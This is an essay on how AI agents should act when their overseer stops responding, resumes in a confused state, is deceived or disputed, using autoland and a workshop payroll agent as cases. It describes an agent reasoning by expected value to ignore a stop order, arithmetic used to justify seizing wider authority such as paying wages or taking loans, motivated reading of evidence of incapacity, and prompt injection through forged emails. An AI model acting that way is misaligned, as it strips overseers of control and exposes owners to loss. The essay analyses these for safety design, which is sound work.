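The argument from advance authorisation is hardest to apply when the principal starts responding again. Suppose a pilot short of oxygen has stopped responding and autoland has taken over. A few minutes later the pilot says in a slow, slurred voice, "I have control", and presses the disconnect button. The pilot earlier told the system to land if they were incapacitated and is now telling it to stop, so it can't obey both instructions.

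A system that decides by calculating expected value will often disregard the new order. Suppose again that the action is 70% likely to be good (+10) and 30% likely to be bad (−10), and that stopping is worth 0. A capable person says "stop" only if the action is bad, while a confused person says it half the time regardless. If the system thinks the person is 30% likely to be capable, hearing "stop" raises its estimate that the action is bad from 30% to 44%. Acting still has a positive expected value, so the system carries on. It obeys only if, before hearing the order, it thought the person was at least 40% likely to be capable.

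The result is worse if stopping leads to a default worth −100. A capable person would then never say stop, because even the bad outcome of the action is better than the default, so the robot treats the order as proof that the person is confused. Its reasoning is valid given its model, but the model leaves out whatever the pilot may have noticed, such as the truck on the runway.

The earlier authorisation doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies only while the pilot is incapacitated, and the pilot's incapacity is now in dispute. If the system relies on the authorisation to reject the order, it is again judging for itself whether the condition that frees it from oversight holds, this time while a person is objecting.

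A system can check who is giving an order without judging that person's state of mind. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. According to the paper, designing agents that defer to legitimate authority but resist misuse is an unsolved problem. Refusing a hijacker's order is consistent with corrigibility because the hijacker was never a principal, but refusing the rightful pilot because the pilot sounds confused conflicts with it.

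A system can obey a stop order without stopping every task at once. Potham and Harms describe an agent that is painting a car when its principal tells it to shut down. It starts to put the brushes away while asking whether to stop immediately or tidy up first, and the principal decides. An aircraft can similarly abandon the landing but keep flying level until the pilot takes the controls. If the pilot then stopped responding again, the original authorisation would apply again.

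An agent can sometimes justify resisting one principal more firmly when another would support it. In an example from Potham and Harms, several people are jointly an agent's principal, and one of them gets drunk and threatens another with a knife. The agent disarms the drunk person and then checks that it understood the situation. It can do this without replacing human authority with its own, because some of the people it answers to would want it to step in. A second pilot could similarly support a takeover by autoland.

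A lone pilot has no such colleague but could ask in advance for a lockout, which makes the aircraft ignore any later order to stop unless the pilot passes a test. The lockout might save lives, and a pilot might reasonably want one for a 20-minute landing. But while it lasts, a pilot who fails the test can't turn the system off, so the system isn't corrigible, even though the pilot requested the lockout. The lockout may still be right, because a system can be beneficial without being corrigible. The designer has to justify giving up some corrigibility for safety, though, which is much harder for an AI agent whose task has no natural end than for an aircraft that will soon land.

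## What a general-purpose AI should do when its overseer does not answer

Emergency autoland has one task, a short list of possible actions and a clear end point, when the plane has landed. A general-purpose AI agent may have none of these. AI agents now work for days at a time and act through people's email and bank accounts, so an agent may be partway through an open-ended job, such as running a company's accounts, when the person who assigned it stops answering.

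Silence is also much weaker evidence of incapacity in an office than in a cockpit. People leave messages unanswered because they are asleep, travelling or busy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a business owner is out of contact for 36 hours four times a year for innocent reasons, and once every 50 years because she is incapacitated. Then

P(incapacitated | 36 hours of silence) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 4) ≈ 0.5%.

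Incapacity would account for only about one in 200 such silences. In the aircraft example, the probability of incapacity after an alarm and an unanswered challenge was 82%.

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can often stop without hurting anyone, and its user is rarely the only person who can control it. The developer who built the product and the company that supplies the model can usually still shut the agent down. But they know little about the user's affairs, so they can seldom tell the agent what the user would want.

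*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that agents take many steps between human checks, so an early mistake can compound before anyone notices. It rates managing financial accounts as high risk, one level below healthcare and critical infrastructure, because financial failures can cause significant but correctable harm.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI (2025) set strict rules on autonomy in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The agent and the user must agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In one example, an agent has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. The agent may not go beyond the scope, even if that seems best for the user. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms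 a new scope.

The timer covers incapacity implicitly, since the agent stops whether the user is unconscious or on a long flight. But read strictly, the ban on exceeding the scope would also prevent an agent from calling an ambulance for its user, unless the scope covered emergencies.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A user's silence can easily create such a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage limiting this judgement, under which a model may help a user think through a decision but must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made. An agent that is 99% sure its owner would approve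 a payment therefore still does not have her approval.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in a German trade publication, describes one of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying anyone whose bank details have changed. Under the Spec's new section on oversight, models should support correction and shutdown, and flag evidence that someone has compromised their oversight.

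Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, but users can now cancel the rule on limiting side effects. An owner who cancels it to save time will have less protection if she later stops responding.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, favours becoming passive over taking control when the chain of authority is compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model. This guidance is for cases where the wrong people are giving the orders, not for incapacity as such. An owner in hospital is still the rightful principal, and her instructions still stand. But the same preference for passivity is a reason for an agent not to take over her business.

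These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Keeping the principal able to decide

Potham and Harms want an agent to "beep for advice" before irreversible or unclear decisions. Their examples suggest what it should do if nobody answers. In one, an agent notices that a refrigerator door is open. Closing it does little harm even if the principal left it open on purpose, because the principal can open it again. But if the principal left it open by mistake, the food may spoil, which nobody can undo. The agent therefore closes the door and says that it has done so.

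This reasoning usually favours waiting when money is involved. An agent that holds back a payment today can still make it tomorrow, but may be unable to recover money it has already sent. In another example, an agent is using more resources than it needs. It considers cutting its consumption to 80%, because the principal can use saved resources later but can't recover spent ones, and asks whether that is the right trade-off.

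Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if an employee who isn't paid misses the rent. A purely corrigible agent would give that hardship no independent weight. Potham and Harms disapprove of an agent that is told to throw away all the food in a pantry but donates the good cans to a food bank, because the agent is serving a goal other than keeping the principal in control.

An agent that aims to keep its principal in control has reason to get her medical help if she is unconscious. If she is dead, the agent has no clear way to apply that goal, because there is nobody left to keep in control. Someone with legal authority then has to decide who the agent's next principal is.

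### Five rules for one payroll

Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop with 12 employees uses an AI agent to run its payment accounts. The agent may pay suppliers' bills of up to $2,000 without asking, but the owner approves each payroll herself. She last wrote to the agent at nine on Wednesday evening. It is now nine on Friday morning, 36 hours later, and $40,000 in wages must leave the account by three in the afternoon. She has not answered two emails, a text message or a phone call.

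| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stop | Pays nobody and leaves a list of what is due |
| Continue within the last instructions until a time limit | Keeps paying small bills but leaves the wages, which need her approval |
| Contact a named successor | Asks the bookkeeper she named to approve the wages |
| Take only protective steps | Asks someone to check on her, and calls an ambulance if there are signs of an emergency |
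| Assume wider authority | Pays the wages, and borrows money if the account is short |

A rule that the agent must stop is the easiest to check and gives it no reason to exaggerate the evidence of illness. But if it stops, 12 people are paid late, and anyone who can block the owner's messages for long enough can halt her business. Stopping at the wrong moment can also leave a task half done, with, for example, five employees paid and seven not. OpenAI advised agents to prepare for sudden shutdowns by saving a backup before any irreversible step and recording what they have done and how to reverse it.

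Most silences have innocent causes, so the AI should usually keep working within its last instructions. An owner who spends two days in the mountains still wants the electricity bill paid. But some instructions go out of date faster than others, so each needs its own time limit. An order to pay the electricity bill may be safe to follow for months, while an order to buy timber at the market price may be unwise after a day.

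The owner could have covered the wages with one more instruction: "If I haven't answered by noon on payday, pay the same wages as last month." She would then have decided in advance that her silence authorises this one action. She could also limit the instruction to two paydays, so that the agent doesn't keep paying wages for a year after her death.

If the owner left no instruction for running payroll in her absence, the agent can ask the bookkeeper she named as her successor to approve it. The bookkeeper needs authority only to approve the usual payroll, and the agent gets no new powers. Contacting the bookkeeper may reveal something private, since the owner could be at a clinic or a job interview, but the agent can say only that nobody has approved today's wages. If the owner named no successor, the agent could ask her husband whether she is all right, but his answer would not give him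 authority over the company's accounts.

Some online services already have rules for when a user doesn't respond. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose how many months of inactivity must pass before Google acts. Google first warns the user by text message and email. If the user doesn't respond, it notifies people the user has chosen, and can share selected data with them or delete the account. The password manager Bitwarden has a faster process. A contact named in advance can request access and receives it after a waiting period unless the owner refuses.

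Neither Google nor Bitwarden has to establish that the owner is ill or dead. Google's shortest waiting period is three months, which is fine for handing over old photographs but too long for paying wages. Bitwarden's can be a few days, but a shorter wait makes it easier for a dishonest contact to get access by requesting it while the owner is travelling without a signal.

Protective steps are easiest to justify when a mistake would do little harm. At the rate assumed above, calling an ambulance solely because of 36 hours of silence would be unnecessary about 199 times in 200. Needlessly asking a neighbour to knock on the door would do much less harm. If the owner's watch had also reported a hard fall, the agent should call an ambulance at once, and every agent's scope should include permission to do so.

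Allowing the AI to take any protective action is risky because almost anything can be called protective. Paying wages could be justified as protecting the employees, and so could taking out a loan to protect the business. It is safer to fix a short list of permitted actions in advance, such as calling emergency services, asking a named person to check on the owner, and blocking a card after a fraud alert.

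A simple calculation supports giving the agent wider authority. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the owner would have objected to the usual payroll, that paying it against her wishes would cost $5,000 to put right, and that paying it late would do $2,000 of harm. Then

expected cost of paying = 0.03 × $5,000 = $150

expected cost of waiting = 0.97 × $2,000 = $1,940.

A trusted human manager would probably pay and explain later. The case for stepping in is even stronger if the owner is ill for months and the business will fail without someone to run it.

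But the agent supplies all three numbers, which is the weakness the off-switch game exposed. If the account were $10,000 short, the agent could use similar arithmetic to justify taking out a loan and then selling a machine to repay it.

### The Roman precedent

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks whether people could legitimately give authority to an AI far more capable than they are. One obstacle is what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the idea that knowing better gives someone the right to be in charge. The agent might run the workshop better than the bookkeeper, but nobody has put it in charge. Rost also requires that identifiable people be able to revoke an AI's authority using only the abilities they have. He cites Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and expand.

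The Roman Republic tried to keep emergency power temporary. In an emergency, one of the consuls named a dictator, who held exceptional powers for a stated task and for at most six months. This arrangement lasted about three centuries. But Sulla revived the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

An agent that declares its owner incapacitated and assumes her powers is appointing itself, which a Roman dictator could not lawfully do. The dictator's six-month limit is also a poor model, because an agent with access to a bank account can empty it in a minute. Limits on amounts and types of action matter more for an AI than the length of its term.

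Sulla and Caesar commanded armies that nobody in Rome could stop, so the legal limits on their power held only if they chose to respect them. The workshop's bank should therefore enforce the agent's spending limit, so that it holds even if the agent ignores it.

The workshop's agent can combine the other rules: it should keep paying small bills, ask the bookkeeper to approve the wages and ask someone to check on the owner. If the bookkeeper doesn't answer either, the agent should prepare the payment so that either woman can release it immediately, and let the deadline pass if neither does. This is unfair to 12 people who had no say in the arrangement. But letting the agent pay without approval would weaken the safeguard in every business that uses it, and an owner can avoid the problem with a one-sentence instruction.

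### Forged evidence

Suppose the agent receives an email, apparently from a hospital, saying that the owner is in a coma and her nephew is handling her affairs. OpenAI told its models to treat emails and other outside material as information with no authority, so the agent should not obey any instructions in the message. This is only a partial defence, because a forger can leave the instructions out. If the agent or the nephew gains power whenever the owner is incapacitated, a false claim that she is in a coma is enough to give them that power.

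Forgeries could easily outnumber genuine messages. Among 100,000 similar businesses, the rate assumed above implies 2,000 incapacitated owners a year. If each case produced one genuine hospital email and criminals sent 20,000 equally convincing forgeries, then

P(genuine | hospital email) = 2,000 / (2,000 + 20,000) ≈ 9%.

Silence wouldn't be reliable confirmation either, since an attacker could cause it by hijacking the owner's phone number.

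Attackers can also hide instructions in material an agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which this worked about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is old, and newer models probably resist such attacks better, but an agent that handles payments will attract many more attempts.

The agent can check a claim of incapacity by calling the hospital on its published number, although the hospital may refuse to discuss a patient. It is safer for such a claim to permit very little. The Model Spec's example about changed bank details also applies here. If one employee's details changed on Thursday and the bookkeeper approves the payroll, the agent should pay the other 11 employees and hold the last payment until it can confirm the change by calling the employee on a number it already had.

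### Evidence read in the agent's favour

An agent's goals can distort how it interprets evidence. Suppose an agent is trying to cut a workshop's costs, and a discount on $9,000 of timber expires at midnight. The purchase needs the owner's approval, and her last message was "I can't deal with this today." Most people would assume she was tired or busy. But if the agent could buy the timber without her approval when she is ill, it has a reason to interpret the message as an early symptom.

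An agent's powers can depend on a timer that starts at the last confirmed contact with its overseer and runs out at the same moment whatever the agent concludes about the overseer's health. If a finding of incapacity changed those powers instead, the agent would have a reason to make the finding too readily when it gained power, or to overlook a real illness when it lost power. The agent must still judge whether to call for help, but it gains no control over the business by doing so.

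A developer could also check for this bias in the records of many agents. If agents waiting for approval conclude that the owner is incapacitated after 2% of silences, but agents not waiting for approval do so after only 0.5%, their goals may be influencing the conclusion. Some of the difference could also arise because sick owners leave more requests unanswered.

A second model could assess the evidence without being shown the action the first one proposes. This would keep the proposed action from biasing the assessment, but two models with similar training might still make the same mistakes.

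### A principal who answers but is deceived

Suppose the owner replies at eleven on Friday, from her own phone and with the correct password. A man claiming to be a federal investigator has convinced her that her employees are stealing, and she orders the agent to move the $40,000 to a "safe account" that he controls. The rules for an owner who doesn't answer don't apply, because she is the rightful principal and she is responding, yet she is about to lose the money.

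The agent should explain to the owner why this looks like fraud and suggest that she call the police on a number she finds herself. It is less clear what the agent should do if she insists. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's position, an AI should warn people about a foolish decision but let them make it. Potham and Harms would not count refusal as purely corrigible behaviour, even refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, because an agent that refuses is pursuing something other than the principal's control. By their standard, the agent would warn the owner, check that she meant it and then send the money.

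Refusing to make the transfer is much less than a takeover, because the owner can make it herself at the bank and switch the agent off. The agent would be taking over if it locked her out of the account, or paid the wages after she had told it not to.

A delay may be better than obeying or refusing. US brokerage firms may temporarily hold a withdrawal if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a client who is 65 or older, or whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. They also ask clients to name a trusted contact in advance. The workshop's owner could adopt a similar rule while she is well. The AI would hold any transfer of more than $10,000 to a new account for 24 hours and tell the bookkeeper about it.

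Delusions are harder to handle than fraud because the agent may have no outside fact to check. If the owner becomes convinced that her employees are spies and wants to withhold their wages, the agent can't tell whether she is having a psychotic episode or is in a real dispute that it knows nothing about. It can express concern and decline to help with something illegal, but it has no basis for declaring her unfit.

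### Disputed succession

Suppose the hospital has confirmed by Monday that the owner is unconscious. Her husband holds a power of attorney, her business partner claims authority under the company's articles, and each tells the agent to ignore the other. Potham and Harms say researchers should attack corrigible models to find their weaknesses, and the situations they list for this include unclear authority and conflicts among several people.

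Until a court decides the dispute, the agent can do what both sides agree on, which probably includes paying the wages, and otherwise follow the owner's last instructions within their time limits. It should not side with the person whose orders it prefers. Following the owner's instructions by default resembles the Twenty-fifth Amendment, under which the president gets his powers back if Congress does nothing.

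If both claimants must agree, the business partner could block the wages to put pressure on the husband. A standing instruction from the owner to pay them would prevent this, since neither claimant could cancel it alone. But either claimant should be able to shut the agent down. The agent would then leave them its records and the prepared payroll, and they could still pay the wages through the bank.
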